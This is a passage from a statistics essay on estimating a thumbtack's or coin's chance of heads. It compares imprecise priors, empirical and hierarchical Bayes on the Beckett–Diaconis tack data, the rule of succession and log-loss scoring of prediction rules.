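The person with the flat prior has an estimate within 0.01 of the observed share of heads after 38 flips, while the other person needs 3,800 flips to get that close. So the reply is sound for long experiments, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide after ten flips.

If all n flips land heads, the uniform prior gives tails a probability of 1/(n+2) on the next flip, and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.5/(n+1). After 1,000 heads these are about 0.0010 and 0.0005. The difference is tiny, but the first probability is about twice the second, and it remains so in longer runs. An insurer covering the first tail would therefore charge about twice as much under the uniform prior.

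The reply fails completely when the prior gives the true value zero probability. Suppose someone is certain that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and spreads the prior evenly over that range. The coin then lands heads 700 times in 1,000. The posterior is concentrated just below the upper limit, with a mean of about 0.548 and a standard deviation of about 0.0016. More flips would make this person even more confident that the chance is near 0.55.

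The way to avoid this is to give some probability to every value that is not strictly impossible. If the same person gives 99 per cent to the narrow range and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly from 0 to 1, that 1 per cent grows to about 46 per cent after 70 heads in 100 flips. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips it is practically 100 per cent, and the estimate is close to 0.7. A small doubt is therefore enough, provided the person had it before seeing the flips.

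### Using a set of priors

A person who cannot settle on one prior might use many at once. Heckerman notes that people can reason with upper and lower bounds on their beliefs. Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, developed such a method for cases with no prior information, taking as the model case a closed bag of marbles of unknown colours. For a tack, the method takes every beta prior with the same total a + b = s, whatever its mean. It updates them all on the flips and reports the lowest and highest results. A prior with mean m gives the estimate (h + sm)/(n + s), and m can be anything between 0 and 1, so the estimates run from

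h/(n+s) to (h+s)/(n+s).

Before any flips, this interval runs from 0 to 1. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it runs from 0.583 to 0.75 with s = 2 and from 0.636 to 0.727 with s = 1. Lee's worked example for a software package reproduces Walley's case of one red marble in six draws, where s = 2 gives a probability of red between 0.125 and 0.375.

A person with s = 2 would buy the dollar bet on heads for any price up to the lower end of the interval, 58.3 cents, and sell it for any price from the upper end, 75 cents. Between those prices, the person would decline to trade. The theory allows for refusing to bet, which was one of the weaknesses of the Dutch book argument.

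Bernard gives several reasons for preferring Walley's approach to a single default prior. Any symmetric prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next flip, both before any flips and after 100 heads in 200. Walley's interval with s = 2 runs from 0 to 1 in the first case and from 0.495 to 0.505 in the second. The interval also stays the same if we split tails by whether the coin lands on the left or right half of the table. With s = 1, its ends coincide with classical limits for the next flip, a result Bernard takes from a 1964 paper by Thatcher.

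The width of the interval is s/(n+s), however, so s is the number of flips needed to halve the width from its starting value of 1. With s = 10, the running data give an interval from 0.35 to 0.85, which is too wide to settle most bets. As s grows without limit, the set comes to include every possible prior, and the interval runs from 0 to 1 after any number of flips, because for any data there is some prior strong enough to outweigh them. Bernard summarizes this extreme as "You never learn anything!" As s shrinks to zero, the interval closes on h/n, the estimate from Haldane's prior. Bernard suggests s = 1 or s = 2, large enough to cover the usual defaults and small enough to be useful. This is a sensible compromise, but the flips do not dictate it, and at 60 cents the choice of s decides whether the person buys the bet on heads.

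Even with s = 2, the method is not completely neutral. The probability that the first two flips differ is 2sm(1-m)/(s+1), which is at most 1/3 when s = 2, compared with 1/2 for a fair coin. Someone who uses the method to express ignorance has therefore already taken a view against tacks that are close to fair.

The method also needs perfect records. One head normally rules out θ = 0, which raises the lower end of the interval above zero. But if the person recording the flips has a small chance of misreading each one, a tack that never lands heads could still produce seven recorded heads. Priors in the set that lie almost entirely at θ = 0 or θ = 1 can then stay concentrated there after the data, so the interval runs from 0 to 1 however many flips there are. Someone who started from a single uniform prior could still learn about θ from the same records.

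*A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) lists Walley's model among the alternatives to standard Bayesian methods. The model suits a person who knows nothing about a tack better than one who knows a lot about coins. With s = 2 and 7 heads in 10 tosses, its lower estimate of the chance of heads is 0.583, well above the 0.510 that a Beta(100, 100) prior gives for an ordinary coin.

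## Learning the prior from many thumbtacks

In Beckett and Diaconis's 1994 experiment, two people each flicked each of 16 thumbtacks nine times on each of ten surfaces, producing 320 sets of nine results. According to *Beckett and Diaconis flipping tacks data*, a help page in the statistics package REBayes, the surfaces ranged from rugs to bathroom floors, and the tacks varied considerably in shape and in how often they landed point up. Liu (1996), in *Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayes via Sequential Imputations*, treated the sets for simplicity as if they came from 320 different tacks, and later analysts have done the same.

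These data count point up as a success, so θ here is the chance of what Heckerman calls tails. The tacks landed point up in 1,869 of 2,880 flicks, a proportion of 0.649. The last column of the table gives the expected numbers of sets if every tack had that chance of landing point up.

| Times point up in nine flicks | Sets observed | Sets expected if θ is always 0.649 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
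| 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 48 | 38.1 |
| 5 | 47 | 70.5 |
| 6 | 67 | 86.9 |
| 7 | 54 | 68.8 |
| 8 | 51 | 31.8 |
| 9 | 19 | 6.5 |

The observed counts are more spread out than luck alone would make them. Nineteen sets had nine points up, about three times as many as expected, and 16 sets had two or fewer, compared with an expected 3.6. The chance of landing point up must have varied from set to set.

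### Three ways to estimate a tack's chance

In empirical Bayes, the statistician uses all 320 sets of flicks to estimate how θ varies between tacks, takes that distribution as the prior, and updates it on each tack's own nine flicks. This is a compromise between estimating each tack's θ separately as h/9, where h is now the number of times it landed point up, and ignoring the differences between tacks by giving every one the common rate of 0.649.

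To fit a beta prior, we need the average of θ and the average of θ^2 over the tacks. The average of h/9 estimates the first as 0.64896. For the second, each set supplies the unbiased estimate of θ^2, h(h-1)/72, and these average 0.44063. The variance of θ between tacks is therefore about

0.44063 - 0.64896^2 = 0.0195,

which is a standard deviation of 0.14. A beta distribution with mean m and a + b = k has variance m(1-m)/(k+1), so k + 1 is 0.2278/0.0195, or 11.7. The fitted prior is about Beta(6.94, 3.75), which has the weight of 10.7 flicks. It predicts 19.9 sets with nine points up, close to the 19 observed.

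A tack that landed point up 9 times in 9 then has an estimate of (9 + 6.94)/(9 + 10.7), or 0.809.

| Times point up | Own flicks only, h/9 | Common rate | Fitted prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.649 | 0.454 |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.649 | 0.556 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.649 | 0.657 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.649 | 0.809 |
| Average squared error | 0.0231 | 0.0195 | 0.0106 |

The bottom row averages each rule's mean squared error over tacks whose chances have the estimated mean and variance. For h/9 it is the average of θ(1-θ)/9, which is (0.64896 - 0.44063)/9. For the common rate it is the variance of θ. The common rate has a smaller error than h/9, so on average ignoring a tack's own nine flicks is better than relying on them alone. The fitted prior more than halves the error of h/9. This comparison doesn't depend on the prior's beta shape, because the average error of an add-constant rule depends only on the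 mean and variance of θ.

The data also determine the amount of pooling. If the tacks had differed less, k would have been larger, the estimates would have been closer to 0.649, and each tack's own flicks would have counted for less.

The estimate depends on which landing counts as a success. If another tack from this collection lands point up in 7 of 10 flicks, its estimated chance of landing point up is 13.94/20.7, or 0.674. If it instead lands heads in Heckerman's sense 7 times, the prior for heads is the mirror image, Beta(3.75, 6.94), and the estimated chance of heads is 0.520. Both estimates apply only to tacks flicked along a surface, whereas Heckerman's tack is thrown in the air.

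### What shape is the prior?

Liu put a prior on the whole distribution of θ, an approach called hierarchical Bayes, instead of assuming a beta prior. Liu's prior was a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves distributions. It has a starting guess, here the flat distribution, and a weight c for that guess. As c falls towards zero, all the tacks come to share one chance and every estimate approaches the common rate. As c grows without limit, each tack is estimated separately with a flat prior, so 9 heads in 9 tosses gives an estimate of 10/11, or 0.909.

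The data were most probable with c = 1.02, but one standard deviation either way on a logarithmic scale covers roughly 0.4 to 2.5. With c = 1, the estimated distribution of θ had two peaks; in related fits, they were near 0.52 and 0.79. Liu's explanation for the two peaks, which the paper calls "superficial", was that the two people flicked the tacks in systematically different ways.

Liu also looked for the distribution of θ that makes the 320 counts most probable, with no restriction on its shape. It puts all its probability on three values of θ, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.81, with probabilities 0.19, 0.44 and 0.37. In *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, Roger Koenker and Jiaying Gu report essentially the same solution from a much faster algorithm. With this prior, a tack that landed point up 9 times in 9 has a 0.93 probability of having the highest value of θ, and its estimate is 0.80,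 almost the same as with the beta prior.

Nine flicks per set are too few to tell whether the distribution of θ across the tacks has one hump, has two peaks or consists of three points. The probability of any count is a polynomial in θ of degree nine, so the distribution of θ affects the counts only through the averages of θ, θ^2 and so on up to θ^9. Two distributions that agree on those averages predict the same data, even if their shapes are very different. Koenker and Gu give a similar warning. The estimate after 9 heads in 9 flicks equals the average of θ^10 divided by the average of θ^9, so it depends on an average that the counts do not determine.

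The evidence for two peaks is also weak. The fitted beta prior predicts 38 sets with four points up and 54 with five, compared with 48 and 47 in the data. Over the whole table, a chi-squared test gives 7.5 on 7 degrees of freedom. If the beta prior were right and the sets independent, chance would produce a larger value more than a third of the time.

Donald and Swanson (2025), in *The iterated Dirichlet process and applications to Bayesian inference*, repeated Liu's analysis. Liu's method simulates the 320 chances one set at a time. For each set, the computer either draws a new chance suited to that set's count or copies one already given to an earlier set, favouring those that fit. The computer then weights each run by how well it accounts for the data. Donald and Swanson showed that the proof Liu had cited for this method relies on an assumption that the model violates, and they supplied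 a new proof. Their 10,000 runs were equivalent to only about 244 equally weighted ones, compared with about 227 for Liu's, because a few runs carried much of the weight.

They also predicted the behaviour of a 321st tack. With c = 1, its distribution gives a weight of 1/321 to the flat starting guess and the rest to the simulated chances of the 320 sets. The curve resembles Liu's, with minor differences. Donald and Swanson give no single number for the new tack, but under the beta prior its chance of landing point up on the first flick is 0.649.

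Their invented example shows the same method working on a small collection. A broken souvenir machine mangles seven pennies, and five flips of each give 23 heads in all. Six of the pennies land mostly on heads, and the other lands heads once. With their Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, that penny's flips alone would give an estimate of 0.25 for its chance of heads. Taking the other six into account raises the estimate to 0.461. An eighth penny from the machine would have a 0.633 probability of heads on its first flip.

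### Sixteen tacks, not 320

Since 16 × 2 × 10 = 320, the sets presumably cover every combination of tack, person and surface once, with 20 sets per tack. The version of the data in REBayes records only the number of points up and the number of flicks, so readers can't use it to check whether the two people really flicked differently.

Someone who had the labels could estimate a tack from 180 flicks instead of nine. For a tack with an overall chance of 0.65, that would cut the standard deviation of the observed share from 0.159 to about 0.036. They could also work out how much of the variation came from the tacks, the people and the surfaces, which the fitted prior mixes together.

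The missing labels make the prior look more certain than it is. If the differences are mainly between tacks, the experiment contains only 16 draws from the population of tacks, which is much weaker evidence about a seventeenth tack than 320 draws would be. If they are mainly between surfaces, the experiment contains only ten draws from the population of surfaces.

A Bayesian who treats the 320 sets alike is judging them exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change what the Bayesian expects. The statistician Kempthorne objected to this kind of assumption about schools, arguing that schools plainly differ. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) replies that "exchangeable" does not mean "identical". Tacks can have very different chances of heads and still be exchangeable, provided nobody knows beforehand which are which. But a person who knows that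 two sets came from the same tack should expect them to resemble each other, so for that person the 320 sets are not exchangeable.

### Why one tack cannot supply its own prior

Nguyen and colleagues proved that the same method, choosing the beta prior that makes the flips most probable, fails with a single tack. For 7 heads in 10, the probability of the observed sequence under a prior is the average of θ^7(1-θ)^3 over that prior. This expression is largest at θ = 0.7, where it equals 0.00222, and every beta prior gives a lower average because it spreads some probability over other values of θ. The flat prior gives 0.00076, Beta(7, 3) gives 0.00155 and Beta(70, 30) gives 0.00212. The probability keeps rising as the prior narrows around 0.7, so no finite a and b are best. In the limit, the prior is certain that θ = 0.7, and the estimate is h/n again.

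Matching averages, as we did for the 320 sets, doesn't work either, because a single count provides no evidence of how θ varies between tacks.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried priors of the form Beta(c, c), which leaves only one number to choose. For ten flips, the best c is infinite after 4, 5 or 6 heads, and the estimate is exactly 0.5. After 7 heads the best prior is about Beta(7.5, 7.5), which gives 0.58, and after 10 heads c shrinks to zero and the estimate is 1. The worst-case mean squared error with ten flips is 0.0277, compared with 0.025 for h/n. Of the twelve sample sizes they compared, from 2 to 64 flips, this rule had a lower worst-case error than h/n only at 3 and 5 flips, and it tied at 2.

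### A gain on average

Even with 320 sets, the fitted prior does not improve the estimate for every tack. If we treat the prior as fixed, since one set in 320 hardly changes it, the estimate for a tack with θ = 0.65 has a mean squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.025 for h/9. For a tack with θ = 0.9, the error is 0.021, about twice the 0.010 of h/9, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.649. The prior reduces the error for tacks with θ between about 0.38 and 0.85, and most tacks are in that range if the fitted prior is roughly right.

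Charles Stein and Willard James showed a stronger result for measurements with normally distributed errors. When someone estimates three or more quantities at once, a rule that pulls the estimates together has a smaller total squared error on average than separate estimates, whatever the true values are. Individual estimates may still get worse.

No such rule exists for coins or tacks. Nguyen and colleagues credit this result to Johnson's *On the Admissible Estimators for Certain Fixed Sample Binomial Problems* (1971). Gutmann proved it more generally in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space* (1982). If each problem has only finitely many possible data sets, and the rule for each is admissible, then no rule for the combined problem has a total error that is never larger and sometimes smaller than that of the separate rules. Nine flicks can give only 512 sequences,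 so the theorem applies. Part of the reason is that h/n makes no error about a tack that always lands the same way, so no other rule can do better there. A normal measurement, by contrast, has the same typical error whatever the true value.

So any rule that pools the tacks must have a larger total error than h/n for some combination of true chances. The theorem doesn't show that such combinations are likely. The 320 counts are evidence about the true chances in this collection, and pooling does much better than h/n when the chances are spread like these.

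### Why both schools can accept it

Koenker and Gu explain the classical case with a theorem about applying one rule to many similar problems. Suppose 320 tacks have fixed but unknown chances of heads, and the same rule turns each tack's count into an estimate. The rule's expected error, averaged over the tacks, equals its Bayes risk for a single tack under a "prior" that gives each of the 320 true chances a probability of 1/320. In the earlier table of errors, this means weighting each row by the share of tacks with that θ. These weights describe the collection, so a classical statistician can estimate them like any other unknown quantity, without holding any beliefs about them.

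For a Bayesian, the prior describes what to expect of a tack from this collection, so results from the other tacks are clearly evidence about it. Koenker and Gu write that the two perspectives are "essentially indistinguishable" at this point, and that controversy begins only over where to find the prior.

A strict Bayesian can still object that empirical Bayes uses each tack's flicks twice, once to fit the prior and once to update it, and then treats the fitted prior as if it were known. Koenker and Gu concede this, writing that "we've peeked at the data." The effect is small with 320 sets, because each one contributes little to the prior, but it could be large with seven pennies. In that case the hierarchical method that Donald and Swanson use is safer, because it averages over the possible priors instead of choosing one.

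Neither school has a formula for deciding which objects belong together. Herbert Robbins, who introduced empirical Bayes in the 1950s, wrote that the problems need not be related, and could concern a butterfly in Ecuador and an oyster in Maryland. Koenker and Gu call this "a bit disingenuous", since the method assumes that the problems are exchangeable. If someone added an ordinary coin to the collection and it landed heads 9 times in 9, the tacks' prior would give it an estimate of 0.81. The Beta(100, 100) prior for coins gives 0.52, which is far more believable. We prefer that prior because of what we know about coins, which the 320 sets do not contain.

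## Predicting the flips to come

People who estimate a tack's chance of heads usually want to predict its next flips. After 7 heads in 10 flips, Heckerman's classical statistician uses the estimate of θ, 0.7, as the probability of heads on the next flip, which is a plug-in prediction. The Bayesian instead averages θ over the posterior, which gives a predictive probability.

If we knew θ, the probability of heads on the next flip would be θ, whatever the earlier flips had been. Since we don't, we weight each possible value by its posterior density:

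P(heads next | data) = the integral from 0 to 1 of θ p(θ | data) dθ.

The right side is the posterior mean of θ, which is 8/12, or about 0.667, for the running data and a flat prior. The prediction for a single flip depends only on this mean, so someone with the posterior Beta(8, 4), someone with Beta(800, 400) and someone certain that θ is 2/3 should all accept the same bets on the eleventh flip.

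### Independent flips that change the prediction

Ten heads in a row can change a prediction about the next flip because they are evidence about θ, even though earlier flips don't physically affect later ones. The flips are independent only for someone who already knows θ.

The blog post *Predicting a coin toss* gives the example of a stranger who starts flipping a coin in front of you. The prior assigns a probability of 0.979 to a fair coin and 0.01 each to a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over all values of θ. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1024 with a fair coin and 1 with a two-headed one. After ten heads, the probability is about 0.905 that the coin is two-headed and 0.087 that it is fair, and the probability of an eleventh head is 0.956.

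If the eleventh flip lands tails, the coin cannot be two-headed. Nearly all the probability of a two-headed coin shifts to the fair coin, and the probability of heads on the twelfth flip drops to 0.505. No beta prior behaves like this. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the same observer's beliefs would barely change, because a trick coin could not produce that result, and the probability of heads would still be 0.500.

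### Several flips at once

To predict more than one flip, we need more of the posterior than its mean. The chance of two heads in a row is θ^2, and the posterior average of θ^2 is the square of the mean plus the variance. For Beta(8, 4) this is 0.4444 + 0.0171 = 0.4615. We get the same result by multiplying the probabilities of the two flips, 8/12 and 9/13. The second is higher because the first head raises our estimate of θ, which squaring the posterior mean ignores.

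| Prediction | Average over the posterior | Plug in the posterior mean | Plug in h/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 heads in 10: a head | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| After 7 heads in 10: two heads running | 0.462 | 0.444 | 0.490 |
| After 7 heads in 10: ten heads running | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| After 10 heads in 10: ten more heads | 0.524 | 0.419 | 1 |

The last row comes from multiplying 11/12 × 12/13 × ... × 20/21, which cancels to 11/21. The errors from plugging in grow with the length of the run. After 7 heads in 10, averaging makes ten more heads about three times as probable as plugging in the posterior mean does, because it allows for θ being 0.8 or 0.9. For the same reason, averaging gives a wider spread of results, with a standard deviation of 1.94 for the number of heads in the next ten flips, compared with 1.49 when the mean is plugged in.

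Whether one plugs in h/n or averages over the posterior can change whether a bet looks worth taking. Entropic Thoughts' *Laws of Succession* discusses a puzzle by Rajiv Prabhakar, in which a trick coin has landed heads 10 times in 14 and a friend offers to bet 10 dollars at even money that at least one of the next two tosses will be tails. Plugging in h/n gives two heads a probability of (10/14)^2, or 0.510, so the bet looks worth accepting. Averaging with a uniform prior gives 11/16 × 12/17, or 0.485, so the bet no longer looks worth accepting.

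A classical statistician can estimate θ^2, since it is a chance like any other. Entropic Thoughts therefore goes too far in holding that a true frequentist cannot answer the question because it concerns the future. The harder problem is that classical theory offers more than one estimate. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.510 and the unbiased one, h(h-1)/(n(n-1)), is 0.495, so an even-money bet looks favorable under the first but not the second.

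### After a run of heads

The fraction h/n does worst when the data are extreme. If every flip so far has landed heads, it gives tails a probability of 0, and before any flips it is 0/0 and gives no prediction. Short experiments often produce extreme data. A tack with θ = 0.7 lands the same way every time in 37 per cent of three-flip experiments. In a 1970 paper, which Howard and Matheson reprint, Howard asks whether one head on one toss would justify estimating the probability as 1, and looks for a method that makes sense for any number of tosses, including none.

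Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* that a finite number of observations cannot make anyone certain about the future, so a method that implies certainty must be flawed. A classical statistician can answer that 1 is only an estimate of the chance of heads, reported with its likely error. But a statistician who says this concedes that the estimate should not serve as a prediction by itself.

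Laplace's alternative is the posterior mean under a uniform prior, (h+1)/(n+2), which the logician John Venn later called the rule of succession. Zabell (1989) derives it as a ratio of two integrals, but it also follows without calculus from Bayes's picture of balls on a table. The first ball, which marks θ, and the n balls for the flips divide the table into n + 2 gaps. One more ball is equally likely to land in any of these gaps, because all orders of the n + 2 balls are equally likely. On the heads side of the first ball there are h + 1 gaps, so the probability of heads is (h+1)/(n+2).

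Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years old, he counted 1,826,213 days on which the sun had risen and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise again the next day. Critics have made fun of the argument ever since, often without mentioning that Laplace immediately added that the odds would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons.

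One objection concerns the prior, under which the rule gives the first sunrise a probability of 1/2 and the second, after a single success, 2/3. The rule's predictions also depend on how we divide up time. If we count hours of normal behaviour instead of days, 24 normal hours give another 24 a probability of only 25/49, or about 0.51. After 5,000 years the two ways of counting give almost exactly the same probability, so the choice matters only when the record is short.

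*Not only defended but also applied* (2010) argues that the prior is a minor problem compared with the likelihood, which assumes that the sun has the same chance of rising every day and that the days are independent. Nobody should believe these assumptions. The probabilist William Feller saw the example as evidence against the uniform prior, but the fault lay with the binomial model, which critics usually accept without question. This seems right, and it explains why the rule is more reasonable for a tack, since its flips are close to independent and the conditions are close to stable. The model also fits poorly in Zabell's example of an observer who notes the colour of each raven and then tags it. Each raven counts only once, so the observer is sampling a finite population without replacement rather than repeating a trial with a constant chance.

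The philosopher C. D. Broad raised a different problem in 1918, as *Resolving the induction problem* (2020) recounts. Laplace's method gives zero probability to the sun's always rising, however many sunrises we have seen. This is because after n heads in n flips, the probability of m more is (n+1)/(n+m+1), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. By Laplace's own figures, the sun had an even chance of rising on all of the next 1,826,214 days. The lump of probability at θ = 1 described earlier solves this problem. With a lump of 0.1, ten heads in ten flips give ten more a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.52 under the uniform prior, and give an endless run of heads a probability of 0.55.

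### Scoring predictions

A common way to score prediction rules is by their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, one who gave it 1/10 loses 3.32 bits, and one who gave it 0 loses infinitely many. Ferrie and Blume-Kohout note that the expected loss is smallest when the stated probability is the true one, so the score rewards honest and accurate forecasts.

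Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss over a sequence depends only on the probability the rule gave to the whole sequence. Ryabko (2008), in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series*, calculates this probability for the sequence 01010. The add-one rule gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 1/60, and the add-half rule, (h + 1/2)/(n + 1), gives 3/256. The add-half rule is the posterior mean under Jeffreys' prior, and information theorists call it the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator.

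For the running data, the three rules give these probabilities to each result just before it happens:

| Flip | Result | h/n | Add-one | Add-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | undefined | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | H | 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 3 | T | 0 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 4 | H | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| 5 | H | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| 6 | H | 0.800 | 0.714 | 0.750 |
| 7 | T | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.214 |
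| 8 | H | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.688 |
| 9 | T | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| 10 | H | 0.667 | 0.636 | 0.650 |
| Total loss in bits | | infinite | 10.37 | 10.84 |

The rule h/n fails on the third flip, and no later forecast can make up for that. The other two rules do only moderately well. Forecasting 0.5 every time would have given a total loss of 10 bits, less than either rule's, and the best fixed forecast in hindsight, 0.7, would have given 8.81 bits.

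The losses determine how much money a gambler would end up with by betting according to each rule. Suppose that before each flip the gambler divides all their money between heads and tails in proportion to the stated probabilities, and the winning side pays double. Ten flips then multiply the gambler's money by 1,024 times the probability that the rule gave to the sequence. A dollar would become 78 cents using add-one and 56 cents using add-half, and would be gone after the third flip using h/n. A gambler who knew to use 0.7 for heads from the start would finish with 2.28 dollars. The losses also measure how far a computer can compress the record of flips. According to *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011), a rule that loses L bits on a sequence can be used to encode the sequence in at most L + 2 bits.

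### The worst case

One sequence is a weak test, so we can ask how much more each rule loses than the best fixed forecast in hindsight. This excess depends only on the number of heads. For ten flips it is, in bits:

| Heads in ten flips | Add-one | Add-half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.44 | 2.02 |
| 7 | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| 8 | 1.73 | 2.04 |
| 9 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

In 10 flips, the add-one rule does better than the add-half rule if there are between 2 and 8 heads, and worse if nearly all the flips land the same way. Both rules do worst when every flip lands the same way. In that case the add-one rule's excess is log2(n+1), and the add-half rule's excess grows about half as fast. After 1,000 heads in 1,000 flips, the excess is 9.97 bits for add-one and 5.81 bits for add-half.

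Ryabko reports that if the chance of heads θ stays the same throughout, the add-half rule's total log loss over n flips exceeds that of someone who knows θ by at most ½ log n plus a constant on average, whatever θ is. Krichevsky proved that no rule can do better in the worst case, apart from the constant.

The constant can still matter for short sequences. For a fixed number of flips, the rule with the smallest worst-case excess gives each sequence a probability proportional to its probability under the best fixed forecast in hindsight. Its excess is the same for every sequence. Any other rule must give some sequence a smaller probability, and so a larger excess, because the probabilities add up to 1. For ten flips, this rule's excess is 2.22 bits, and add-half's worst case is 2.50 bits, or 13 per cent higher. At 1,000 flips, add-half's worst case is still 9 per cent higher. *Alpha-NML Universal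 Predictors* (2022) likewise found that add-half is close to optimal only for long sequences, and that the gap closes very slowly.

The best rule also changes if only the next flip matters. The best constant is then the 0.509 mentioned earlier, which *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) also reports. Ferrie and Blume-Kohout describe a rule that does slightly better in large samples by varying the constants. It usually adds 3/4 to each count, but only 1/2 to a count of zero. After ten heads in ten flips, it gives tails a probability of 0.5/11.25, or about 0.044.

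### Smoothing without a prior

A classical statistician can use add-one or add-half without becoming a Bayesian. Both are posterior means, but their worst-case results hold for every θ or every sequence, and nobody has to believe a prior to prove them. Ryabko also shows that add-one's average excess loss on the next flip is at most 1.44/(n+1) bits, or 0.13 bits after ten flips, whatever the true chance. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) describes Laplace's rule both as one of the earliest Bayesian methods and as a rule with an optimal bound on its expected error.

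The prior can also be interpreted without reference to belief. Suppose there is one forecaster for each θ, who always announces θ as the probability of heads. A statistician who wants to do nearly as well as the best forecaster can give each one a starting weight, multiply that weight after every flip by the probability the forecaster gave to the result, and announce the weighted average of the forecasts. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* presents add-half this way, with Beta(1/2, 1/2) as the starting weights. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the statistician chooses the weights to limit the loss.

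Martin and colleagues use no prior. They score each θ by how unsurprising the data would be if it were the true value. After ten heads in ten flips, for example, 0.9 scores 0.42, because if θ were 0.9, 42 per cent of ten-flip experiments would fit it no better than ten heads does. They then choose the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected squared error over all the distributions that fit the scores. After a run of heads, their estimate is below 1 and usually falls between Laplace's and Jeffreys'. They take this as a reason to prefer it, since those two priors differ even though both are meant to express ignorance.

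This reply shows that smoothing does not commit anyone to a prior, but a rule built for the worst case ignores what people know. After 7 heads in 10 tosses of an ordinary coin, add-half gives heads a probability of 0.682. If the coin is fair, the expected log loss on the next toss is 0.10 bits higher than with a prediction of 0.5. A statistician can avoid this extra loss by ruling out coins that are far from fair, but that brings prior knowledge back in.

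### What a trial flip is worth

Suppose you can win a prize by calling the next flip correctly. With a uniform prior, you have an even chance of winning. If you may watch one trial flip first, you should call whichever side it shows, and your probability of winning rises to 2/3. The trial flip is therefore worth a sixth of the prize. With a coin you know to be fair, it is worth nothing, because you would still have an even chance.

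The probability of heads is 0.5 in both cases, so the value of the flip must come from the rest of the distribution. With a symmetric prior, you win after the trial flip if two flips match, which has a probability of

average of [θ^2 + (1-θ)^2] = 1/2 + 2 × variance of θ.

The trial flip is therefore worth twice the variance of θ, as a share of the prize. The variance is 1/12 for the uniform prior, so the flip is worth a sixth of the prize. For the magic-shop tack the variance is 0.175, so the flip is worth 35 per cent of the prize. These values depend on being able to bet on either side. If you could bet only on heads, at a price of half the prize, and could decline after seeing the trial flip, the flip would be worth only a twelfth of the prize under the uniform prior, because you would expect a profit only if it landed heads.

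Under the uniform prior, a second trial flip doesn't improve your probability of winning. It either confirms the first, in which case you make the same call, or contradicts it, in which case heads and tails are equally probable and you may as well make the same call. A third flip can change your call, and raises your probability of winning from 0.667 to 0.7. Knowing θ exactly would raise it to 0.75, so a single flip gives you two thirds of the gain from perfect knowledge.

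The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* include a theorem that waiting for a free observation is strictly better if it might change your decision, where a tie doesn't count as a change. If you start with a uniform prior and see 7 heads in 10 flips, you would call heads, and even four tails in a row would only bring you back to an even chance. Up to four more trial flips are therefore worth nothing, and five are worth less than a thousandth of the prize.

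When the decision is to estimate a number, each flip reduces the expected loss a little, so the question is how many flips to buy. In Howard's 1970 paper, a philanthropist pays 2,500 dollars for a guess at a coin's long-run share of heads, minus a million dollars times the squared error. With the prior Beta(50, 50), the best guess is 0.5 and the expected loss is a million times the prior variance, or 2,475 dollars. Watching n tosses multiplies this expected loss by 100/(100 + n). If the tosses cost 500 dollars plus 4 dollars each, the cheapest plan is to buy 149, which cuts the total expected cost to 2,090 dollars. The first toss reduces the expected loss by 24.50 dollars, so at 25 dollars a toss none would be worth buying.

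## Intervals and the rule for when to stop flipping

An estimate of 0.7 from 10 flips looks the same as one from 1,000 flips, so statisticians usually report a range of values for θ along with the estimate. Classical and Bayesian ranges often have nearly the same endpoints, but they mean different things. The classical range can also depend on the experimenter's rule for when to stop flipping.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated from the flips by a rule that, whatever θ is, would produce a range containing θ in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments. Statisticians call this success rate the rule's coverage. A 95 per cent credible interval is a range that holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability for θ. Someone who started with a uniform prior and saw 7 heads in 10 flips can say that θ lies between 0.390 and 0.891 with probability 0.95. A classical statistician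 cannot say that about a confidence interval, because its 95 per cent is the rule's coverage over repeated experiments.

Wolpert's lecture notes, *Statistical Inference*, give an example in which a rule's coverage differs from how sure we can be of its answer once we have seen the data. An instrument reads either θ + 1 or θ - 1, with equal probability, and we take two readings. If they differ, θ must be the midpoint. If they agree, θ is one above or one below them, and the rule guesses one below. The rule is right every time the readings differ and half the time when they agree, so its coverage is 75 per cent. But once we have seen the readings, we know that the answer is either certain or a toss-up, and Wolpert finds it absurd to report 75 per cent in either case. A classical statistician can reply by working out the success rate separately for readings that differ and readings that agree.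 This is sensible, but it means judging the rule by a smaller set of imaginary experiments, and the statistician must decide how far to narrow that set.

### Seven in ten and ten in ten

The textbook confidence interval takes h/n and goes 1.96 standard deviations either way, because a normal curve has 95 per cent of its area within that distance of its centre. The true standard deviation depends on θ, so the formula uses h/n in place of θ:

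h/n ± 1.96 √[(h/n)(1 - h/n)/n].

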